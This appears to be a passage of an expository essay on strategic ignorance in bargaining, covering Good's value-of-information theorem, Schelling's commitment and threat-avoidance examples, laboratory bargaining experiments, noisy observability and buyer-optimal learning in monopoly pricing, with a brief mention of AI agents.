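# Strategic ignorance in bargaining and cooperation, and its use by AI agents

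## When knowing more can hurt a negotiator

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to learn something because of how other people will respond to that choice. The whole benefit comes from their response, not from saving money or effort. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Knowing more can hurt a negotiator because the other party notices what she finds out and adjusts his demands to it, whereas in most of life a useless fact does no harm. The same applies to an AI agent that negotiates for someone, except that its designers decide much of what information it receives.

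Suppose a company must sell a building by Friday. Its negotiator asks the company not to tell her the deadline, and she makes sure the buyer knows that she doesn't know it. The buyer would otherwise have stalled until Thursday, expecting her to panic as the deadline approached. Now he gains nothing by stalling, because she won't know that the deadline is close.

A negotiator who knows the deadline but keeps it secret is less protected than one who doesn't know it, because she will probably give ground as it approaches, and an attentive buyer can see her do it. Someone who leaves a 400-page file unread because reading it takes a week is saving effort, and someone who leaves a medical result unopened out of dread is avoiding bad news, regardless of how anyone else would respond. Real cases mix these motives. A rough test is to imagine that the information takes no effort to get and causes no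 distress. Ignorance is strategic if the person would still turn the information down when others would know she had it, but would take it if nobody could ever find out. The unread file and the unopened medical result fail this test because their owners would look once the effort or the dread was gone.

The test also shows why it matters who can see the ignorance. If the buyer doesn't believe that the negotiator is ignorant of the deadline, he stalls anyway, and she has given up a useful fact without gaining anything. Ignorance is public if the other parties can observe or verify it, and private otherwise. Taneva and Wiseman model public ignorance in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, where agents can openly refuse to view their private signals (observations that carry information about something unknown).

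### Why free information cannot hurt someone deciding alone

The standard result is that knowing more does not hurt. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability) should always accept free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Leonard Savage gave the intuition: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

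The proof is short. Say an observation can come out in two ways, p or q. For any act a, write V(a, p) for the part of its expected payoff that comes from the cases where the observation is p, and V(a, q) for the rest. Someone who decides blind must pick one act for both cases. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each case separately. So the comparison is

max over a of [V(a, p) + V(a, q)]  ≤  [max over a of V(a, p)] + [max over a of V(a, q)].

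Whichever act is best without a piece of information is still available after learning it, so a person can't expect to do worse by learning it first. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates this with a one-dollar bet on a horse. Suppose the bet pays even money and the horse wins half the time, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster predicts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the races where he predicts a win and 20% of the others. A person who bets only after a favourable tip expects to make 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 dollars. If the tipster is useless, the tip is worth zero, which is the least it can be worth.

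In the early 1950s, David Blackwell established when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. As Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) state his theorem in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, source I is at least as good as source J, whatever the payoffs, exactly when someone with signals from I could garble them, for example by adding random noise, to reproduce signals like those from J. Someone with the better source can therefore always discard information and decide as if they had the other one.

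The important assumption behind these results here is that looking does not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. Looking may change the person's beliefs about the horse, but not the horse itself. Many puzzles in decision theory break this independence condition, as Wheeler notes, citing Joseph Kadane, Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish (2008). Games routinely break it, because one player's decision to look can change what another player does.

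Someone deciding alone can also have reason to avoid information, though the two cases below are not strategic ignorance because neither depends on a second person. Wheeler discusses people who hold a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. An observation can widen that range whatever its result, an effect called dilation, so they may reasonably prefer to skip it. Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock with 60 possible hand positions, which a glance reveals only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the viewer pays 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on "even" and loses. If the hand is at 52, she bets on "odd" and loses, so she does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow grant that it is contested whether a glance gives evidence of this kind.

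### Red or black

Good's advice fails in a card game for two players. A dealer lays a card face down, and it is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second player names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 1. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets 50 and the other gets nothing.

When neither player has seen the card, the second player should name the opposite colour from the first, because a 50% chance of 50 is better than a certain 1. Each player then expects 25. If the first player looks at the card in full view of the second, her best move is to name the true colour, since naming the false one never earns her more and earns her nothing if he contradicts her. He understands this, so he repeats her choice and both get 1. If she looks without his suspecting it, she names the true colour, he names the opposite as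 before, and she gets 50.

| What the first player does | How the second player replies | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | Names the other colour | 25 | 25 |
| Looks openly | Repeats her colour | 1 | 1 |
| Looks secretly, unsuspected | Names the other colour | 50 | 0 |

She learns the same fact in the last two cases, but it leaves her 24 worse off in one and 25 better off in the other. So the harm comes from how the second player responds to her knowing it. Savage's remedy, ignoring the card and guessing at random, doesn't help her either. If the second player believed her promise to do this, she would gain by breaking it, and he can work this out.

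The possibility of a secret look is also a problem for anyone who wants to profit from staying ignorant. Suppose the first player can peek for free and the second player can never tell whether she did. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy, he copies her and both get 1, just as if she had looked openly. If he ever contradicted her, she would gain by peeking, so she would peek every time and name the true colour, and then he shouldn't contradict her. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, makes a related point about standard economic models: if getting and processing data cost nothing, an agent could look privately and process the data perfectly. Ignorance earns the 25 only if the other party believes in it, either because he can check it or because staying ignorant is in the agent's own interest. In this game,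 she gains by peeking once he believes she is ignorant, so he has to be able to check.

Information can also hurt the player who has it without leaking to the other player. Wheeler reproduces an example by the economist Martin Osborne, retold here as a story about trust. The first player can take a certain 1 or trust a partner. A trusted partner can cooperate, which gives both players 2, or gamble on one of two equally likely states of the world. Gambling gives the first player 0 and gives the partner 3 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ignorant partner would average 1.5 from gambling and so prefers to cooperate, which makes it worthwhile for the first player to trust them. A partner who knows the state would gamble and get 3 if trusted. The first player foresees this and plays safe, so the informed partner ends up with less than 2. (How much less depends on a free parameter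 in Osborne's table; one natural value gives 1.) Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* has a game with the same pattern and adds a case in which the partner is secretly informed. The partner gets 2 when ignorant, 1 when the other player knows that the partner is informed, and 3 when the partner is informed but the other player believes otherwise.

Here ignorance removes a temptation and so works as a commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. A player with more information has more strategies, because she can make her action depend on what she has learned. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved the converse, that any expanded set of strategies can be represented as the result of better information in some suitably built game. Formally, then, declining to learn something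 is the same kind of move as giving up some of one's own options.

### What the other side must be able to see

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the usual examples of harmful information rest on a mistaken comparison, because they compare equilibria of two different games. In the card game, having the first player look openly changes what the second player knows as well as what the first player knows. To isolate the effect of the first player's information, Neyman put both situations inside one larger game and gave one player more information while leaving everyone else's unchanged. He proved that in this setting the better-informed player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

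Suppose the first player in the card game sees the card with probability s, and the second player knows s but not whether she saw it. If he contradicts her, he wins only when she guessed wrong, which gives him 25 × (1 − s) on average. Copying her gives him 1. He therefore contradicts her when s is below 0.96, and she gets 50 if she saw the card and 25 if she didn't. Above 0.96 he copies her, and she gets 1 either way. The sighted player never does worse than the blind one at any value of s, because the second player can't treat them differently and the sighted player is again free, as in Savage's argument, to ignore the card and guess at random.

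None of this refutes strategic ignorance, but a player gains by not knowing only if others can respond to the fact that she doesn't know. Lehrer and Rosenberg interpret Neyman's point in much the same way, saying that players would rather not receive information because the others would know that they were receiving it. High values of s hurt honest players, since a player who really didn't look gets 1 instead of 25 if the second player is nearly sure that players of her sort look.

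Liu's case of the secretly informed partner differs slightly from the larger card game, because the other player holds a false belief, while the second player in the card game has the odds right. In both cases, the other player no longer responds in the way that made the information harmful. Liu also finds that when probabilities are ambiguous, dilation can keep the value of information negative even when the other player doesn't know about the information. That loss belongs with the exceptions for a lone decider.

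### Games in which more information is safe

Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are the clearest case where knowing more can't hurt. A player's equilibrium payoff is the most she can guarantee against any reply. Extra information gives her more strategies and takes none away, so this guarantee can't fall, even if her opponent knows she has the information. Lehrer and Rosenberg extend Blackwell's ranking to repeated zero-sum games in which only one side receives information about the game. The safety of extra information depends on the players starting with the same beliefs. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show that even a minor departure from common beliefs, or from the zero-sum condition, can make a player reject information. They find such cases even among coordination games, where one would expect public information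 to help.

Extra information is also safe in some games of common interest. In *Positive value of information in games* (2001), Bassan, Gossner, Marco Scarsini and Shmuel Zamir consider games where, given the players' information, a single combination of payoffs is best for everyone. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so they could still end up in a worse one when better informed. The condition is close to necessary. Whenever players disagree about which efficient outcome in a range of feasible payoffs is best, some game with that range has an equilibrium under less information that one player strictly prefers to every equilibrium under more information.

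Negotiations normally fall outside both classes. Buyer and seller both gain from a deal, so the game isn't zero-sum, and each wants a different price, so no single outcome is best for both. No general theorem therefore rules out information hurting a negotiator, though it need not hurt in every negotiation. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, go further by considering small changes to a game. They prove that almost every game can have a negative value of information at the margin, unless the allowed changes are restricted in advance.

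Partial ignorance can also be useful. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which a player can buy a chance of learning her opponent's move. A small chance helps her, but above a threshold the opponent switches to a safe strategy to avoid exploitation, which leaves her worse off. In the version where she is certain to see the move, both players end up with 0. She would commit to ignoring what she saw if she could.

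That player would have done better not to learn her opponent's move. An agent in a negotiation has four sorts of thing that it may decline to learn:

- its own valuation, meaning how much the deal is worth to it;
- the other side's private facts, such as its costs or the quality of what it is selling;
- the other side's commitments, including the threats and offers that Thomas Schelling's negotiators arrange not to receive;
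- the costs or consequences of its own acts, such as what it would give up by keeping a promise.

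## Refusing to receive threats and offers

A negotiator can gain by not learning what the other side has committed itself to, because a final offer or a threat only influences someone who knows about it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) reached this conclusion in *An Essay on Bargaining* by considering the opposite tactic, in which a negotiator limits his own options and makes sure the other side knows.

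In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to its only buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. Each knows the other would give way rather than lose the deal, so the price could end up anywhere in that range. The buyer settles it with a bet, an enforceable agreement to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. The bet lowers his reservation price (the worst price at which he still prefers a deal to no deal), and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet binds firmly only if the third party is hard to reach.

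To avoid such complications, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" first, he wins, because the seller must then choose between $16,000 and no sale. If the seller first says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer pays $19,000. In both cases, the other party loses because he heard the offer while he was still free to accept it.

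Suppose the two men bargain by post. An offer binds its author when he signs it, but the other man learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 when the seller's signed offer of $19,000 is already in the mail, neither can accept the other's terms and there is no sale. So before signing, each man has to consider whether the other has already signed.

Suppose the seller is at sea and can send letters but not receive them, and the buyer knows this. The buyer can't deter the seller from signing at $19,000 by committing first, because the seller won't read the buyer's letter in time. If the buyer expects the seller to sign, then signing at $16,000 gets the buyer nothing, while holding back gets him a $20,000 house for $19,000. So the buyer holds back, and the seller wins even if he isn't the first to act.

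This works only if the buyer knows the seller is out of reach. A buyer who thinks his letter will arrive signs it, and the result is a stalemate. Schelling says much the same about a party who doesn't understand the other's commitment ceremonies, such as a foreigner who doesn't know that "cross my heart" is binding. Such ignorance can be an advantage if the other party fully appreciates it, because the other party then realises that only his own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

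It also works for only one side at a time. If both men are at sea, each has a reason to sign and no way to learn that the other has done so, and they may lose a sale worth $4,000 between them. (Writers on AI agents call this kind of contest a commitment race.)

### Threats that never arrive

A threat differs from a final offer in that the person who makes it would rather not carry it out. A creditor who threatens a ruinously expensive lawsuit over a small debt hopes to gain from the debtor's fear, and would lose money by suing. He has a reason to commit himself to suing only if he expects the debtor to receive the threat. Schelling therefore argues that a potential victim can defend herself by being unavailable for messages, even when everyone can see why she is doing it. A racketeer, for example, can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling also suggests a law, which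 he grants may be impractical, to confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives immediately, so that the kidnapper has nobody to ask for a ransom.

Being unreachable protects a potential victim only if it starts before the threatener commits himself. If he has already committed when the messenger finds her out of town, he carries out the threat even though she never received it.

Blocking only some threats can leave a victim worse off than blocking none. Say the threatener demands 5, and carrying out the threat would leave him 2 worse off and the victim 10 worse off. A victim who gets the message pays. If the message gets through with probability r, committing to the threat earns the threatener 5r − 2(1 − r) on average, which is positive when r is above 2/7, or about 29%. A victim who always gets the message loses 5. If she gets it only half the time, she still faces the threat and loses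 7.5 on average, because half the time she suffers the 10 without having had the chance to pay. The threatener gives up only when r falls below 2/7, and then she loses nothing.

Being reachable can also create a threat where there was none. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo, who is governing in the Duke's place, plans to execute a prisoner. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo tells her that he will have her brother tortured unless she sleeps with him. Schelling (1960) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that Angelo had nothing to gain from the torture until there was someone he could threaten with it. The sister could have avoided the threat by staying out of reach, but then she could not have pleaded for her brother. Negotiators usually face the same tradeoff, because one who can't hear threats can't hear a good offer either.

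A party can sometimes keep sending messages while refusing to receive them. A firm that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency still gets its demands to the debtors, but no longer hears their pleas or threats. Delegation can also limit which subjects a negotiator may discuss. In the 1956 essay, Schelling describes tariff negotiators who have authority over cheese and cars but no instructions that would let them take notice of other goods. A government that wanted to threaten them with a punitive tariff on something else would have to wait for another occasion.

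Soldiers facing a riot can't get out of earshot. Rioters can intimidate the local police by hinting at ostracism or violence later on, because the police have to go on living among them. Schelling suggests that outsiders do better partly because they are bad at picking up such hints. He mentions the federal troops in Little Rock and the state troops who put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed. This is a conjecture about two episodes, and the outsiders surely differed from the local police in other ways too. His point about what the rioters believe is more useful. A rioter who thinks his threat will be understood may make it, and then have to carry it out, which would hurt everyone. So the soldiers should show that they aren't taking in any messages by keeping moving, avoiding eye contact, not blushing at jeers, and acting as if they couldn't tell one rioter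 from another.

A secret ballot keeps the threatener ignorant, rather than the voter. She hears the threat, but he can't find out how she voted, so he can't make the punishment depend on her vote. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because if a voter were free to prove how she had voted, a blackmailer would demand the proof. Any protective ignorance that a person can waive has the same weakness if someone is in a position to press her to waive it.

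A motorist at a busy crossing needs much less proof of his ignorance. If he sees a policeman's signal and drives on, the policeman is obliged to give him a ticket. If he avoids looking and drives on, the policeman may think he is just stupid, and has little reason to leave the traffic to chase him. The policeman would even prefer not to notice a driver who obviously knew, because noticing would oblige him to act. When punishing someone is a burden, the enforcer may accept a fairly weak excuse. The driver has to look away before he sees the signal, because people can't convincingly promise to forget what they have seen. Schelling gives this as one reason for using mediators.

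### Dividing 10 with a blind partner

Schelling's cases show how the reasoning goes, but they don't measure how much a person gains by not seeing an offer. A simple game does. Two people divide 10 by each naming a demand in whole units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The first mover names her demand, and the second mover sees it before naming his. If she demands 9, he can ask for 1 or wreck the deal, so she gets 9. (If she demanded 10, he would lose nothing by wrecking it.)

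Suppose he makes sure he can't see her demand, and she knows this. Going first no longer helps her, because the two are in effect choosing at the same time. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is now an equilibrium, and 9 for her and 1 for him is still one of them. But the equal split is a focal point, Schelling's term for an outcome that stands out and that each player can expect the other to think of. If both demand 5, not seeing her demand has raised his share from 1 to 5.

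Their demands may clash, for example if she asks for 6 and he asks for 5, but he has little to lose. Demanding 5 is better than taking a certain 1 if the demand succeeds more than one time in five.

He gets none of this benefit if she doesn't know he is blind. Suppose she can't tell whether he looks, and he would demand 5 if he didn't. Asking for 9 gets her 9 if he looks and nothing if he doesn't, so she asks for 9 if she thinks the chance that he looks is above 5/9. He will look, just as the first player in the card game peeks when nobody can tell.

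The 5/9 threshold means that a blind second mover doesn't have to convince her completely. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, analyze a game between two firms in which the first mover behaves as if unseen as long as the chance that the second mover can see is at most 2/3. People also respond to such odds in experiments. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, told both players the probability that the second mover would learn the first mover's demand. When that probability was lower, first movers asked for less and uninformed second movers asked for more.

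### Do people choose not to look?

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, let the second mover decide whether to see the demand. In each of 15 rounds, their 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points with a randomly drawn partner, under the same rules as the division of 10. Each subject kept the same role throughout. In one version, before making her demand, the first mover learned whether the second mover would see it. In another, she made her demand without knowing this. In a third, the second mover decided only after the demand had been made, and in a fourth, he always saw it.

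When the first mover would know whether they had looked, fewer than 40% of second movers chose not to look at the start, but the share rose steadily to more than 85% by the end. When the first mover wouldn't know, most second movers looked from the beginning, and the share who didn't settled at around 10%. People evidently recognised at once when information was useful, but took much longer to recognise when it was harmful. They seem to have learned from experience, since second movers who had earned more in earlier rounds without looking were more likely to choose not to look again.

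| Second mover's choice | First mover demands | Second mover demands | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, and she knows it | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Looks, and she knows it | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Blind, but she can't tell | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Looks, but she can't tell | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

On average, second movers earned about 15 points more when they were publicly blind than when they openly looked. Those who were blind in private earned about 12 points less than those who looked in private, because they kept asking for half while first movers asked for 60.

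First movers earned far less than the 99 points that the theory predicts against a partner who looks, because second movers who saw a greedy demand often preferred to spoil the deal. In the version where second movers always saw the demand, 70% of those facing a demand for 80 asked for more than the 20 that remained. This also explains why first movers lost nothing, on average, when their partner was publicly blind, since they asked for less but got it more often.

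The clashes that theory predicts were therefore rarer among the publicly blind pairs than among the pairs in which the second mover openly looked. The blind pairs collected an average of 92.4 of the 100 points, compared with 77.1 for the others. In the blind pairs, each side asked for exactly 50 nearly nine times out of ten. This result probably overstates the benefit of blindness a little, because strangers dividing points have an obvious equal split, whereas a buyer and a seller who don't know what a house is worth to each other have no such number to settle on. The second movers also chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

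### When the view is only blurred

Complete blindness might not be necessary. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a first mover loses her advantage if there is even a slight amount of noise in the second mover's observation of her choice. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. One can think of two firms. The leader produces either aggressively or moderately, and the follower either yields or holds its ground. The leader's payoff comes first:

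| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by being moderate whatever the follower does, so the follower holds and both get 4. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, it yields to aggression and holds against moderation. The leader therefore chooses aggression and gets 5, while the follower gets 2 instead of 4.

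Now suppose the observation is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader is aggressive, it will dismiss any sign of moderation as an error and yield anyway. The leader could then raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by being moderate, so certain aggression can't be an equilibrium. Certain moderation can be one, because a follower who is sure of it will dismiss any sign of aggression and hold, and the leader then can't do better than the 4 it gets from moderation.

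The argument depends on the payoffs, and in the division of 10 a noisy view protects the second mover much less. The equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same as when the players choose simultaneously, so the noise makes 5–5 possible again, but 9–1 remains possible too. If any demand can produce any reading, a second mover who is sure that his partner asks for 5 can dismiss an apparent 9 as an error and stick to 5, while one who is sure that she asks for 9 will settle for 1.

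Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if players never randomise. If they may randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect sight. If the follower misreads 1% of the leader's choices, the leader in this equilibrium is aggressive 99% of the time. The follower yields to every sign of aggression and to about 49% of the signs of moderation. A sign of moderation is equally likely to come from a misread aggressive choice (0.99 × 0.01) or from a real moderate one (0.01 × 0.99), so the follower does equally well by yielding or holding firm. It holds firm about half the time when it sees moderation, so the leader has nothing to gain by being moderate more often. The leader averages 4.99 and the follower 2.01, almost what they get with perfect sight. Van Damme and Hurkens also give a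 theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find more generally that, apart from special cases in the payoffs, at least one outcome that rational players could reach with perfect sight survives a little noise.

In Turocy's calculations, the equilibrium that favours the leader exists as long as the follower's observation is right at least 75% of the time. Below that accuracy, the follower is safe because only the moderate outcome remains, unless the observation is wrong so reliably that the follower can just reverse it.

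Laboratory evidence supports van Damme and Hurkens. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a very similar game. When 1% of the signals about the leader's action were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders chose the aggressive action in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Followers in the noisy games refused to yield to a signal of aggression in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on that. To protect themselves, followers would have had to disregard signals that were right 90% or 99% of the time. A slightly unreliable channel therefore probably won't protect a negotiator from the other side's commitments.

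The first mover's advantage also depends on the kind of noise. Bagwell's follower can dismiss a surprising signal because any signal might be an error. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) shows that when firms choose from a continuous range of quantities, the first mover regains its advantage if each quantity can produce only a narrow enough range of signals. A follower who gets a signal far outside the expected range then knows that the leader chose a different quantity than expected.

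A small charge for looking can have the same effect as noise. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 2004 result by Várdy that if the second mover must pay even a little to see the first mover's choice, the first mover's advantage disappears in every equilibrium in which neither player randomises. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do won't pay to look, and a leader who knows that the follower won't look goes back to being moderate. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this to many standard games. The leader doesn't need to check that the follower is ignorant, since paying to look would waste the follower's money. The follower gains far more from the leader's moderation than from saving the charge.

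Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that this protection exists outside the models, because it requires the follower to be completely certain about the leader. A follower with even slight doubts about the leader's rationality or preferences will pay something to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. In Bagwell's example, a follower who expects moderation but allows a 5% chance of aggression gains 0.05 on average by looking, because if it sees aggression it can yield and get 2 instead of holding and getting 1. That follower would pay a fee of 0.01 to look, but not a fee of 0.10.

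## Not learning one's own valuation before a price is set

Schelling's negotiators avoid hearing the other side's offers, but a buyer who hears every offer can still gain by not knowing exactly how much a product is worth to her. A seller sets his price by what he thinks she would pay, and what she would pay depends on what she has learned. She can therefore lower the price by limiting what she learns, provided he knows she has done so.

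Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to a buyer. It costs the seller nothing to make, and he makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she knows her value, he charges 3, because selling half the time at 3 earns him 1.5 on average, while selling every time at 1 earns him only 1. If she doesn't know it, he charges her average value, 2, and in both cases she gains nothing on average.

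Now suppose she has a 75% chance of learning her value, and the seller knows this but can't tell whether she learned it. At a price of 2 she buys if she is ignorant or if she knows the product is worth 3, which earns him 1.25 on average. At a price of 3 she buys only if she knows it is worth 3, which earns him 1.125. So he charges 2, and she gains 1 whenever she knows the product is worth 3, or 0.375 on average. (She does best if her chance of learning is just under 80%. Above that, he goes back to charging 3.)

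Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, finds that an agent about to receive a contract offer benefits from having some chance of staying uninformed when there are two possible states of the world. Kessler concludes that the agent is never perfectly informed in equilibrium, even if the last bit of information is free. Bedard (2017), in *The strategically ignorant principal*, proves that in some cases the party proposing the contract also strictly prefers not to be fully informed, whichever equilibrium the two sides play.

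### The best signal for a buyer

A buyer can be partly informed in ways other than having a chance of learning everything. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) asked which of all possible signals is best for the buyer. In their model, the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, and both sides know how likely each value is. She sees only a signal of her value. The seller knows how informative the signal is but not what she saw, and he makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She buys if her estimate (her average value given the signal) is at least as high as the price.

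Only her estimate affects whether she buys, so the problem is to find the best possible distribution of estimates. The options are limited because each estimate is an average over the values that could have produced it, so estimates have the same mean as the true values but are less spread out. If her value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a signal that reveals only whether it is above 0.5 gives her an estimate of 0.25 or 0.75. No signal could give her estimates of 0 and 1 half the time each, because her true value is rarely that extreme. Formally, the true values must be a mean-preserving spread of the estimates, which means that adding noise with an average of zero to the estimates would reproduce the distribution of true values.

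The best distribution runs from a lowest estimate q to a highest estimate B. The probability that her estimate is at most s is

G(s) = 1 − q/s, for s from q up to B,

and the remaining probability, q/B, falls on B itself. A seller who charges a price p in this range makes a sale with probability q/p, so he earns p × q/p = q on average, whatever p is. If he charges less than q he always sells but earns less than q, and if he charges more than B he sells nothing. Economists call this demand unit-elastic: a higher price loses exactly enough sales to cancel the gain.

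No other shape is better for the buyer. Roesler and Szentes prove that if the seller's best price against any other signal earns him π, then some signal of the form above also earns him π, is no more informative than the original, and lets him sell every time at a price of π. The buyer then gets her average value minus π, which is the most she can get while he earns π. Finding the best signal therefore only requires finding the lowest q for which the estimates could come from the true values.

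When all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the lowest possible q is about 0.2037 and B is about 0.87. The buyer gets the highest estimate about 23% of the time. The seller makes a sale 81% of the time if he charges 0.25, 41% at 0.50 and 25% at 0.80, so he earns about 0.2037 on average at each price.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer expects | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
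| Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only whether her value is above 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 0 | 0.375 |
| Her exact value | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The buyer-optimal signal | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the best signal, the buyer gains more than twice as much as she would by learning her exact value. But partial ignorance doesn't always help. If she learns only whether her value is above 0.5, the seller raises the price to 0.75 and she gains nothing.

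With the best signal, she buys at 0.20 whatever her estimate, including the one time in five when the product is worth less to her than that. The signal helps her only by making higher prices no more profitable for the seller. He earns the same at every price from 0.20 to 0.87, so he might pick a high one. She can prevent this by choosing a slightly different signal, which loses her almost nothing and makes him earn a little less at every price above the lowest.

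Roesler and Szentes also work out every division of the gains that a signal can produce. In the uniform case, any division is possible as long as the buyer gets at least 0, the seller gets at least 0.2037 and their total is at most 0.5. The signal that is best for the buyer therefore leaves the seller with the minimum of 0.2037.

### When the seller can't see what she has learned

At a price of 0.20, the buyer would save about 0.02 on average by checking whether the product is worth less than that to her before buying. In Roesler and Szentes's model she can't check, because her signal is fixed before the seller sets his price. If she could secretly learn more, she would, and a seller who expected this would no longer have a reason to charge 0.20.

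*Learning before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2022) analyzes a seller who sets his price without seeing what the buyer has learned about her value or how informative her signal was. If learning is free, there are many equilibria, and buyer and seller agree on which are better. In the best for both, she learns her exact value and he charges 0.50, as in the third row of the table. In the worst, he charges about 0.715 and she buys only 28% of the time. She gets just above 0.04 on average, and he gets about 0.20.

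The buyer's estimates in this worst equilibrium have exactly the same distribution as under the buyer-optimal signal, so the seller is again indifferent among all prices from 0.20 to 0.87. When he can see how informative her signal is, he can respond with any of these prices, including the lowest. When her learning is hidden, the price must also leave her with no reason to learn more, and Ravid and colleagues show that only 0.715 does this. Her signal always reveals whether her value is above or below 0.715, so at that price she already knows whether to buy. At 0.20 she doesn't know this, so she would learn more.

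Ravid and colleagues prove that as a positive cost of learning shrinks toward zero, equilibria converge to the worst of those possible when learning is free. If learning were actually free, the two sides might instead settle on the best equilibrium, in which the buyer learns everything.

To see why, suppose learning costs something and the buyer can predict the price. She then needs to know only whether to buy, so she pays for a signal that gives her either a high or a low estimate of her valuation. The seller's best reply is to charge a price equal to one of the two estimates. At the low price she buys whatever the signal shows, and at the high price she gains nothing by buying, so in either case she would do better not to pay for the signal. She therefore learns something in equilibrium only if the price is unpredictable. The seller will randomize over a range of prices only if they all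 earn him the same, which requires her estimates to have the unit-elastic shape. They keep that shape as the cost of learning approaches zero, and the only equilibrium with free learning that has it is the worst one.

Ravid and colleagues work through an example in which the cost of learning is a constant κ times the variance of the buyer's estimates. When κ is 0.37, the seller charges about 0.71 roughly half the time and otherwise picks a price at random between 0.20 and 0.87. The lower κ is, the more often he charges 0.71. Their figures imply that cheaper information makes the buyer worse off in this range, with her payoff after learning costs falling from about 0.07 when κ is 1 to about 0.04 as κ approaches zero.

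The outcome can be even worse when the product costs at least as much to make as the buyer values it on average. A buyer who can learn at almost no cost then learns nothing and never buys, although a fully informed buyer would sometimes have bought. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having low-cost access to it, and suggest that mandatory information sessions may help buyers more than brochures. They cite a 2018 finding by O'Hara and colleagues that bond traders who had traded more often got better prices for the same bond on the same day. This fits the theory, but frequent traders may also be better at finding other dealers.

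The result assumes a standard regularity condition on the distribution of values. Without that condition, the seller still ends up with his lowest possible profit as the cost vanishes, but the buyer's payoff isn't necessarily her lowest.

The buyer therefore loses most of her gain from ignorance when learning is private, much as the possibility of a secret look ruined the card game for both players.

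### Choosing what the product will be worth

A buyer can also influence the price by choosing how much she will value the product. In *Information design in the holdup problem* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2020), the buyer picks any distribution of values between 0 and 1. She then learns her exact value, while the seller sees only the distribution. A student choosing a degree is in a similar position, because an employer can see the degree but not how productive it made her. This is a version of the hold-up problem, in which people invest too little because the other side can take the returns in later bargaining.

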